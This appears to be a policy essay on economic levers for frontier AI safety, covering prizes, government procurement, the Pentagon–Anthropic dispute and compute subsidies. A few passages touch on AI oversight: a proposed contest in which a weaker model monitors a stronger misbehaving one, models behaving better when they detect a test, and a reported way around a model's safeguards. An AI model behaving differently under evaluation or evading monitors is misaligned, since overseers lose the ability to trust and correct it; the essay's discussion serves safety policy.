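The first rules rewarded approval in the United States without requiring new research. Novartis won the first voucher in 2009 for a malaria drug that many other countries already used. Knight Therapeutics won one in 2014 for miltefosine, which India had approved more than a decade earlier, and sold the voucher for $125 million. In 2017, Congress tightened the rules for tropical diseases to require new clinical studies.

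Studies of the vouchers have found little effect on research. Hwang and colleagues (2019) found that the childhood disease programme didn't change how many new drugs started clinical trials, although drugs became more likely to move from the first stage of trials to the second. All seven drug companies that the US Government Accountability Office (2020) interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but companies that hope to keep the vouchers have good reason to say so.

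A company can't win a prize by relabelling old spending as new, but it can win one for an old result. If a sponsor offered $100 million for a way to detect deception in AI models, a lab might already have an unpublished method. Paying for it could still be worthwhile if the lab had to share it, but the prize wouldn't have caused the research.

### AI safety prizes so far

The largest completed contest close to AI safety is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built AI systems to find and fix software flaws without human help. DARPA offered $8.5 million in the final (DARPA, 2025). ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, committed a further $20 million for prizes and for putting the systems to use (ARPA-H, *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*).

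Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung researchers, won $4 million in August 2025. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million, according to CyberScoop. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote fixes for 11.

DARPA helped finance the teams before the final. It gave seven small companies $1 million each near the start and $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final. Together, these payments were more than twice what it paid out in the final. Each finalist also had a budget for computing and AI models, according to Trail of Bits (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied models but didn't compete.

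Prizes for work on the safety of AI models themselves have been much smaller. The SafeBench competition, funded by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, offered $250,000 for new ways to measure safety. That would pay for about five and a half hours of the example lab's safety work. CAIS, the non-profit that ran the competition, reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* that it received nearly 100 submissions and chose eight winners, three of whom received $50,000 each.

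The UK-led Alignment Project is larger, but it awards grants before researchers do the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a fund of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute planned a second round for summer 2026 but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year was unlikely. The leading labs have also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million for outside researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

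In October 2026, a non-profit called SFC announced a more unusual prize, offering between $5 million and $20 million to non-government groups that get frontier labs to help inspect each other's models before release. 杨 (2026) reports in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* that Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded AI safety, will give at least $5 million. An independent auditor leads each inspection and hires a second lab as a contractor to supply experts and compute. The prize goes to the outside group, which can win only by persuading two labs, neither of which needs the money, to take part.

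### What a $100 million prize is worth to the example lab

Suppose someone offers $100 million for a safety result, and the example lab thinks it has a one-in-four chance of winning in two years. The prize's expected value is $25 million. At the lab's 15% discount rate, that is worth $18.9 million today, which is what the lab spends on research in about eight hours.

The prize can still influence the lab, because the lab would compare it with the cost of one project rather than with its whole research budget. Suppose the project costs $20 million and is worth $12 million to the lab without the prize, the same 60 cents per dollar as in the testing example. Spending the $20 million on capability work would bring in $26 million, so the safety project falls $14 million short. The prize more than covers the difference, so the lab enters.

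If four labs make the same calculation and one wins, the sponsor pays $100 million for $80 million of extra work. That is $1.25 per dollar of extra work, compared with $2.70 for the refundable credit in the middle case. The prize looks cheaper because the sponsor pays nothing for the $400 million of safety work the lab already does. But the four labs may duplicate much of each other's research, and this estimate assumes that none of them would have done the project without the prize.

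The result is also fragile. The lab stays out if its chance of winning falls below about 19%, or if chips are scarce. Suppose $12 million of the project's cost is for chips that customers would rent for $24 million. Counting the chips at their rental value, the project costs the lab $32 million, while the prize and the project's other benefits bring in only $30.9 million.

A prize also pays late, which is worst for OpenAI because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta can wait more easily. A lab that applied a 30% discount rate because it was worried about its next funding round would value the prize at $14.8 million.

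### Do prizes move outsiders more than labs?

*AI safety prizes* (Delaney, 2026) suggests limiting some prizes to people outside frontier AI companies because cash motivates them more. A small company that spends $10 million a year and has a 5% chance of winning $100 million has expected winnings of $5 million, which is half its yearly budget but only 0.025% of the example lab's research spending. University teams and security companies won DARPA's contest, and most of them planned to put the prize money back into research or a product.

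But the small company has to pay for the work first. Investors who want a 30% yearly return would put in at most about $3 million for that 5% chance. *pulling on ai safety with money* argues that billions of dollars in prizes would attract such investors, much as they already fund risky start-ups. That could work for a series of large prizes if investors trusted both the sponsor and the judges. DARPA's early payments are a safer way to bring in people without money.

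Outsiders also lack access to models and computing power. Leading labs do most of the safety research on the largest models, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, which also argues that the field makes too little use of academics. A prize can't give a professor access to the internals of an unreleased model or a month's use of 10,000 chips. So for some problems, the people a prize would motivate most are the least able to solve them.

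A prize might motivate a lab's researchers even if it doesn't change the lab's priorities. A $100 million prize split among a team of 20 would give each person $5 million. With a one in four chance of winning, the expected value is $1.25 million per person, not far below OpenAI's reported average of $1.5 million a year in share-based pay. But employers normally own what their staff invent, and the researchers would still need a manager to approve the project.

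Arbel thinks prestige could do more than money. He proposes a presidential medal for AI safety, modelled on the Baldrige Award for quality, which carries no cash prize. He cites a government-commissioned estimate that the Baldrige programme's benefits were about 820 times its costs. I doubt the award caused benefits that large, since well-run companies are more likely to compete for it. Still, researchers care about recognition, and a medal costs almost nothing. Arbel also says that labs can't easily fake their way to the top of a public safety ranking. I'm less confident about rankings, because companies often train models to do well on public tests.

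### Can anyone specify a safety result?

DARPA was able to plant flaws in software and check whether each team's system found and fixed them, but most safety problems have no known answers to check against. Delaney thinks prizes suit hardware for verifying how companies use their chips, because engineers can describe in detail what the hardware should do, but he is pessimistic about writing a technical specification for solving alignment.

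Part of the problem is statistical. If a model behaves dangerously with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it passes n independent tests is:

(1 − p)^n

A sponsor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to be as confident that it is below 1 in a million. A lab can run that many tests automatically, but the tests have to resemble real use, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. A pass is also weak evidence about the next model, which may be much more capable.

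Safety scores tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a prize for the highest score could go to a lab just for having a more capable model. A sponsor could avoid this by giving every entrant the same model and paying only for the improvement. But labs won't hand their newest models to competitors, so the contest would have to use an older or open model, and the winning method might not work on the newest ones.

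Methods for catching a model that misbehaves are easier to specify. Delaney suggests a contest in which a weaker model monitors a stronger one that has learned to misbehave. The rules might require the monitor to catch 95% of harmful actions, raise false alarms on no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, and add at most 5% to compute costs. An agent that takes a million harmless actions a day would still set off up to 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check them. The 5% limit would rule out a system like OpenAI's, which added about 20%.

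Entrants would still design their monitors for the attacks they expected. The sponsor could keep its tests secret, pay a separate team to break the winning monitor and hold back half the prize for a year. These measures would make the result more trustworthy, but the delayed payment would make the prize less valuable to companies that are short of cash.

A precise target can also miss what the sponsor needs. In 2009, Netflix paid $1 million to a team that improved its predictions of how viewers would rate films by 10%, but it never used the team's full system because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

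Prizes are also less needed where the target is clearest. A commenter on *pulling on ai safety with money* says that AI systems may already be able to solve problems with reliable scores. If so, a lab or sponsor could solve such a problem by giving AI agents more chips, without holding a contest. The author replies that prizes are most useful when we can define the final result but don't know how to reach it, because AI systems do better when they can see their score improve along the way.

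An advance market commitment avoids part of this problem if the lab pays some of the price. Suppose an outside company builds a monitor that costs $10 million a year, and a sponsor agrees to pay $7 million of that for each lab that uses it. The sponsor still needs a basic specification, but a lab probably won't pay the other $3 million for a tool that doesn't work. But the lab will judge the monitor mostly by what it does for the lab, so it might buy one that stops agents from deleting customers' files and refuse one that mainly protects third parties.

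## Procurement terms and customers' demand for safety

A sponsor that promises to buy a new safety tool has to find the money for it. Governments, banks and hospitals that already buy AI could instead write safety requirements into their existing contracts. Whether a supplier accepts or turns down the contract depends on how much revenue is at stake, how much it would cost to comply and how its other customers would react.

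Suppose the example lab has $20 billion of revenue a year and keeps half of each extra dollar after paying to serve the customer. A contract worth $100 million a year then leaves the lab with an extra $50 million. If the buyer asks for security work that costs $20 million a year, the lab should agree. If the buyer's terms would drive away 1% of the lab's other business, the lab should refuse, because it would lose about $100 million a year after accounting for the cost of serving those customers.

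A requirement gives a lab a much stronger incentive when many buyers ask for it, because the lab pays for the work only once. If the lab keeps half of each contract's revenue after other costs, one $100 million contract would not justify a $200 million security programme, but ten would, because together they add $500 million before the programme's cost.

### How much the US government buys

In mid-2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. That is at most about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026, which Particle News puts at roughly $14 billion, and about 0.15% of its annualized revenue at the third-quarter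 pace.

TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* makes a similar calculation for OpenAI. A $200 million award, counted entirely in one year, is 0.8% of the roughly $25 billion a year that OpenAI was reportedly bringing in by early 2026.

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for the labs' models. In August and September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered theirs to federal agencies for $1, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents. The labs presumably hoped that officials would get used to the products and pay more later.

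Anthropic also sells to the government through other companies, so its total federal business was larger than these contracts suggest. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected the company to lose more than $150 million in yearly revenue immediately if the government cut it off, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic thought hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone could be at risk. Even $500 million would be only 1.5% of what it earned in the first nine months of the year.

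The government therefore probably provides around 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue directly. It has more influence over some labs with parent companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, earns billions of dollars a year from NASA and the Pentagon, and Google sells cloud computing to the military. An official unhappy with either company's AI lab could threaten the parent company's other government business as well as an AI contract.

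### What federal purchasing rules ask for

The main rules for civilian agencies date from 2025 and mostly concern data, competition and bias. In April, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to protect government data, avoid depending on a single supplier and favour American AI. Agencies must also test and monitor any AI they use for "high-impact" decisions, such as who receives a benefit. In December, after an order from President Trump against "woke AI", the office told agencies to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must also provide basic documents about how a model works and how people may use it.

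These rules may protect people who deal with a federal agency, but they do little to prevent severe harm. They don't require a lab to show that its model would refuse to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or that the model won't deceive the people testing it.

Among procurement terms, security rules come closest to a demand for safety. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified work. So a lab will do slow and expensive security work to win government business. The rules are meant to protect the government's information, but some of this work probably also makes a model harder to steal.

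The military's main demand was that suppliers not use their contracts to prohibit anything the law allowed. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause to that effect in every contract for AI services.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them do many things it prohibited for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it always banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

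In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

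At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions.

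Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei sent him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

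OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified military systems on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It reportedly accepted "any lawful purpose" while keeping the same two limits elsewhere in the agreement, according to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an anonymous analysis critical of the government. It isn't clear who would decide whether a particular use broke those limits. Altman urged the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard a few days before OpenAI's announcement.

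Anthropic's limits on the military's use of Claude were also purely contractual. The company couldn't see how Claude was used or stop the military from breaking the rules, so the dispute was about what each side would agree to in writing.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it. The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had it. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur while they were discussing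 how to use its new model, Mythos.

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its own AI suppliers, but not to order its contractors to boycott one. If that distinction holds, the government can threaten only a supplier's sales to the government itself and to contractors for their government work on sensitive systems.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

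The two courts had partly different concerns. Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude from outside. The majority in Washington noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Because of such restrictions, a model can refuse a task in an emergency even if nobody at the company can reach it. But the best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

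Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to threaten companies that use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because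 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but the wider federal ban and the boycott remain blocked.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic risked. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. Losing $3 billion in revenue would have meant losing more than a fifth of its yearly total at the February pace. A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to risk a lot of money for their principles.

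More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The design software company Figma warned its investors that having built features on Claude might make it harder to sell to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A large buyer's terms can therefore affect a lab through customers the buyer never deals with directly.

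But Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News, and to $68 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both could be true, since revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. Anthropic was also short of chips, so it may have sold other customers some of the capacity that government customers gave up.

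Lin blocked the measures within a month, so this episode didn't fully test what the government can do to a lab. Anthropic still considered the danger serious enough to warn investors that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports.

The government also needed Anthropic's product. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly started using Mythos. A lab with an ordinary product would have found it harder to refuse the government's terms.

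OpenAI might also have found it harder to refuse. TBR argues that Anthropic's exclusion made OpenAI the default choice for military buyers, which could raise its valuation as well as its sales. A lab that has to keep raising money may care about a government contract for its effect on valuation, even if the contract brings in less than 1% of its revenue.

The dispute shows that government purchasing can work for or against AI safety, depending on who is in office and what they want from the product. In this case, the most important so far, the government used its power as a buyer to remove a supplier's restrictions. Its reasons were understandable, since an army doesn't want a company deciding which lawful operations it can carry out.

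### A model of business customers

Businesses provide much more of the labs' revenue than the government does, and they have their own reasons to want safe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to talk to customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a trip, the agency bears the cost, not the provider. The provider still has a reason to make the chatbot safer, because agencies will pay more for one that makes fewer mistakes like this.

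The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each company then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to do more safety training itself, and competes with the others for customers. A company's cost for each unit it sells is:

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of safety examples the provider trains the model on, and k is the number the company adds. The cost that would remain after perfect training is a, while b measures how much accidents cost the company. A higher β means that extra examples reduce accidents faster. The provider's examples are less relevant to each company's task than the company's own, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well they carry over.

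Suppose 100 companies buy the model, ρ is 0.5, and examples cost the same for everyone. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, each company benefits as much as it would from 50 of its own. One more example from the provider would save each company a hundredth of an example, or one example in total. That saving equals the provider's cost, so 2,500 is the best number for the industry. But if the provider can recover only half of the companies' savings through its fees, it stops at 625.

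The companies then make up the difference. If each one wants the equivalent of 60 examples, it collects 35 itself instead of 10. The chatbots end up equally safe, but the industry has to collect 4,125 examples instead of 3,500. The provider's underinvestment only wastes money in this case, but it can make the products less safe if the companies rely entirely on the provider for safety training.

Tsoy finds that a provider invests less in safety if it charges per use instead of selling a flat subscription, because per-use fees lead companies to use the model less. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage.

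Competition among the buyers can raise or lower their investment in safety. A company with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals, so each invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But strong competition also reduces profits, which can leave companies with less reason to invest, including in safety.

### Audits, fines and subsidies in Tsoy's model

In the example with 100 companies, an audit that forced the provider to collect 2,500 examples would save the industry money but make the chatbots no safer, because each company would cut its own safety training to match. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot would improve safety if it required more than the equivalent of 60 examples. Fines for accidents would also improve safety, because they raise b and so make each company want more safety training.

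If the companies already do some safety training, subsidizing them to do more makes their products safer, while subsidizing the provider mostly moves the work from the companies to the provider. A subsidy to the provider improves safety only when the companies do no safety training themselves.

A safety tax credit could lead a lab to do more safety work while its customers did less. The lab could honestly report its own increase, and a tax authority that checked only the lab's accounts would not see the customers' reduction.

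Fines and strict standards also reduce profits, so they could slow the use of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid this but cost public money. Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce every rule perfectly, which is optimistic because there is no agreed way to measure safety.

The biggest limitation of Tsoy's model is that it excludes catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors that become predictably less common as training increases. If a stranger used an AI model to make a biological weapon, a travel agency that used the same AI model would bear almost none of the harm, so b is close to zero for that kind of harm. When b is zero, neither the provider nor the companies do any extra safety training. Business customers could therefore push a lab to fix all the errors that hurt them and still give it no reason to work on the worst ones.

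### Do businesses pay for safety?

There is little direct evidence of how much businesses will pay for a safer model. Businesses do commonly ask software suppliers for an independent report on how they protect customers' data. Suppliers provide this report because so many buyers ask for it, but the report mainly protects the buyer.

The Pentagon dispute gave customers an unusual chance to reward a lab for taking a stand. Quartz reports that when OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% in a day. Downloads of Claude rose 51% over the same weekend. The number of clients spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic also more than doubled after February.

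The consumer figures probably reflect the dispute, because they changed so suddenly. But they cover only a few days, and even after a 295% increase, uninstalls could involve a small share of ChatGPT's users. The growth in large clients is much weaker evidence. Anthropic released better models during the same months, and a company that doesn't care about autonomous weapons might pay $1 million a year for a model that writes good code.

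Some of the evidence goes the other way, such as the complaints from customers that led Anthropic to loosen some of its safeguards.

Arbel is more optimistic and uses seat belts as an example. Ford offered them for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained little. Three years later, Volvo made a better belt standard equipment and let its competitors copy the design, and it eventually became famous for safety. Customers can therefore come to value safety that they first ignored. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, and it would have been harder to build a brand on protecting pedestrians.

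### Giving certified labs an advantage

If customers won't pay for safety measures that protect other people, the government could reward labs that take them. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give labs with good safety practices priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He also suggests a tax credit for customers who buy from certified labs, worth, for example, 10% of what they spend on AI.

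Suppose certification would win the example lab another $200 million of federal business a year. The lab would keep $100 million of that, so it would accept safety requirements that cost up to $100 million, or a quarter of its present safety budget. If the certified model cost agencies 5% more than the alternative, the government would pay an extra $10 million. That would be much cheaper than a tax credit, provided the lab wouldn't otherwise have done the safety work and the agencies were going to buy a model anyway.

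The lab would lose interest if the requirements also delayed its new models, since a delay that cost it 1% of its other sales would cancel out the whole benefit. Agencies that get a model for $1 have very little business to offer, so the government would have to start paying real prices before a preference could have much effect.

The tax credit for customers would influence the lab much more, but it would also cost much more. If businesses spend $16 billion a year with the example lab and can all use a 10% credit, the government gives up $1.6 billion. Suppose the lab gets half of this benefit by raising its prices or selling more. It would then accept requirements that cost up to $800 million, twice its safety budget. At that limit, each dollar of extra safety work costs the public $2. If the certificate requires only $50 million of extra work, each dollar of that work costs the public $32.

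Arbel points to tax incentives for energy-efficient products, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign what they sold in the United States. A tax credit for AI could likewise influence labs in other countries. But an efficient refrigerator also lowers its owner's electricity bill, and officials can measure how much power it uses. Resistance to deception, one of the properties Arbel would include in certification, wouldn't save most customers money in this way and would be much harder to test.

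The requirements would also have to go beyond what labs already do. A certificate based mainly on access for outside evaluators would reward Anthropic and OpenAI for their existing practices, though Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI might have to change more to qualify.

A lab would also have to believe the preference would last. Anthropic spent 18 months getting its security clearance. Three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, the president ordered agencies to stop using its products. The example lab would lose money if it had to spend $150 million up front to earn $100 million a year and a new administration withdrew the preference after one year. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the preference into law, so that a defence secretary couldn't remove it with a memo.

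## Conditions on chips, data centres and public support for compute

A lab can turn down a government contract worth 1% of its revenue, but it can't train a model without chips, electricity and a building. Governments and suppliers control access to much of this, and they could ask for safety work in return. They could offer careful labs cheaper compute, or stop a lab from going ahead until it meets a requirement.

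### Who controls what a lab needs

| What a lab needs | Who can attach a condition | Safety conditions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land and power | US Departments of Defense, Energy and the Interior | Security and model testing, from January to July 2025 |
| Permits | Federal agencies, states and local governments | None in the federal order of July 2025 |
| Loans and loan guarantees | Federal departments, with money from Congress | None in the federal order of July 2025 |
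| Investment tax credits | Congress | None in the credit for chip factories |
| Publicly owned computers | The research agencies that run them | Some schemes favour safety research |
| Chip exports | US Commerce Department | Security rules in January 2025, never enforced |
| Cloud contracts | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other suppliers | Mostly general rules on acceptable use |

Publicly owned computers matter more to academics than to frontier labs. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the largest, has about 5,400 specialised chips, while a frontier lab uses hundreds of thousands. A lab therefore has little reason to accept conditions in exchange for time on such a machine, though free time could help outside safety researchers.

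Export rules mainly affect labs that build or rent data centres abroad. A January 2025 rule would have tied large foreign chip purchases to security standards. It also extended export controls to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

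### Federal land, with and without conditions

On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites where companies could build data centres for frontier AI by the end of 2027. The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) would require companies to pay fair market value for the land and arrange their own supply of new clean electricity, so the government was mostly offering speed rather than money.

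In return, a company had to follow government standards for protecting everything at the site, including model weights. It also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to cooperate on research and evaluations of any model it developed, ran or stored there. The agreement did not set a standard that models had to meet in these evaluations.

Opening a data centre sooner can be worth a lot to a lab. Suppose a federal site lets the example lab open one six months early, and the centre brings in $2 billion a year. If the lab keeps half of that, it gains $500 million and would accept conditions costing up to that amount, while the government would pay very little.

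The departments were supposed to announce the winning companies by 30 June 2025, but President Trump revoked the order on 23 July, and nobody found out whether labs would take the deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticises the old order for its "pages of DEI and climate requirements", so Trump may have revoked the safety terms only because they were in the same document.

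Trump's replacement order offers more support and sets fewer conditions. Data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, or $500 million of investment, can qualify for loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental reviews (Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The order still makes federal land available, and it contains no AI safety condition.

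### OpenAI's request for a 35% credit

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to help extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts for the electricity grid. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that this would lower the cost of capital and bring in private money. The credit covers 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* gives the earlier rate of 25% and notes that Congress would probably have to approve the extension.

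The amounts are far larger than in any proposal for a safety credit. Lehane put planned investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centres at over $400 billion in three years. If all of it qualified, a 35% credit would come to $140 billion. Much of that would go to the partners that own the buildings and chips, so a safety condition would have to bind the lab that rents them as well as the owner. A company that owes no tax can take the chip-factory credit in cash, so OpenAI's losses wouldn't reduce the credit's value.

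Suppose the example lab builds a $10 billion data centre and gets a $3.5 billion credit, on condition that it doubles its safety effort to $800 million a year for five years. The extra work costs the lab $2 billion, so it accepts easily. The condition would cost the public $1.75 per extra dollar of safety work if Congress created the credit only to get that work, and nothing if Congress was going to create the credit anyway.

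Political debate over the request was mostly about money. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that taxpayers would bear the risk while executives and investors took the profits. She sent the White House five questions about jobs, supply chains, public funds and meetings with AI companies, but none about what the labs should do to make their models safer.

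### Suppliers that own part of the lab

Cloud suppliers could set safety conditions without waiting for Congress, but several of them own shares in the labs that would have to meet them. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Nvidia has invested in both labs.

Suppose a supplier owns 10% of a lab worth $100 billion and rents it $5 billion of compute a year at a 30% profit margin. Cutting the lab off for a month would cost the supplier $125 million in lost profit. If the lab's value also fell by 5%, the supplier would lose another $500 million on its shares. A supplier without shares would lose only the $125 million, so it would find it much easier to enforce its own rules.

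Amazon's behaviour in June 2026 is a partial counterexample. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model, even though Amazon had a lot to lose if Anthropic lost business. But according to a person familiar with the discussions, Amazon was answering a request from the administration, and it left the government to decide what to do.

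### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Public support for data centres makes compute cheaper for safety and capability work alike. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between the two:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p is the compute a lab uses for performance and X_s the compute for safety. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each, while α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as models improve. If θ is 1.5, a model with 1% better performance has about 1.5% lower odds of being safe, unless the lab does more safety work.

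Safety here means the odds that a lab doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. The labs also compete for a prize. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a lab with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. If q is that chance, σ the probability that nobody causes a disaster, d what a disaster costs the lab, and r the price of compute, the lab chooses its spending to maximise:

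σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

The prize is worth 1, and a lab collects it only if no disaster happens. In another version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster.

If a lab multiplies all its compute by c and keeps the same split, its odds of safety are multiplied by:

c^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles performance. Doubling a lab's compute then multiplies its odds of safety by about 1.19 if θ is 0.5, and by about 0.84 if θ is 1.5. If the odds start at 9 to 1, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 91.5% in the first case and falls to 88.3% in the second.

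The paper's result for identical labs is that more expensive compute makes AI safer if θ is greater than α/β, and cheaper compute makes it safer if θ is smaller. With these numbers, the threshold is 1. If θ is above 1, a data-centre credit given to every lab without conditions would make a disaster more likely. If θ is 1.5, a lab that doubles its compute for performance needs about 2.8 times as much compute for safety to keep the odds of a disaster the same. The example lab would have to raise its spending on safety chips from $300 million to about $850 million.

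Nobody knows what θ is for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpful and harmless chatbots improve at similar rates as models grow. But that evidence comes from 2022 models, and avoiding rude or harmful answers is a different problem from controlling a system that can do its own research.

### Why helping the careful lab can backfire

Governments could also give cheap compute to only one lab. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided labs lose something in a disaster. The other labs can no longer compete, so the favoured lab spends its cheap compute on safety. This assumes that the prize has a fixed size. In practice, a better model earns more money even without a rival, so the leader would still have a reason to hurry.

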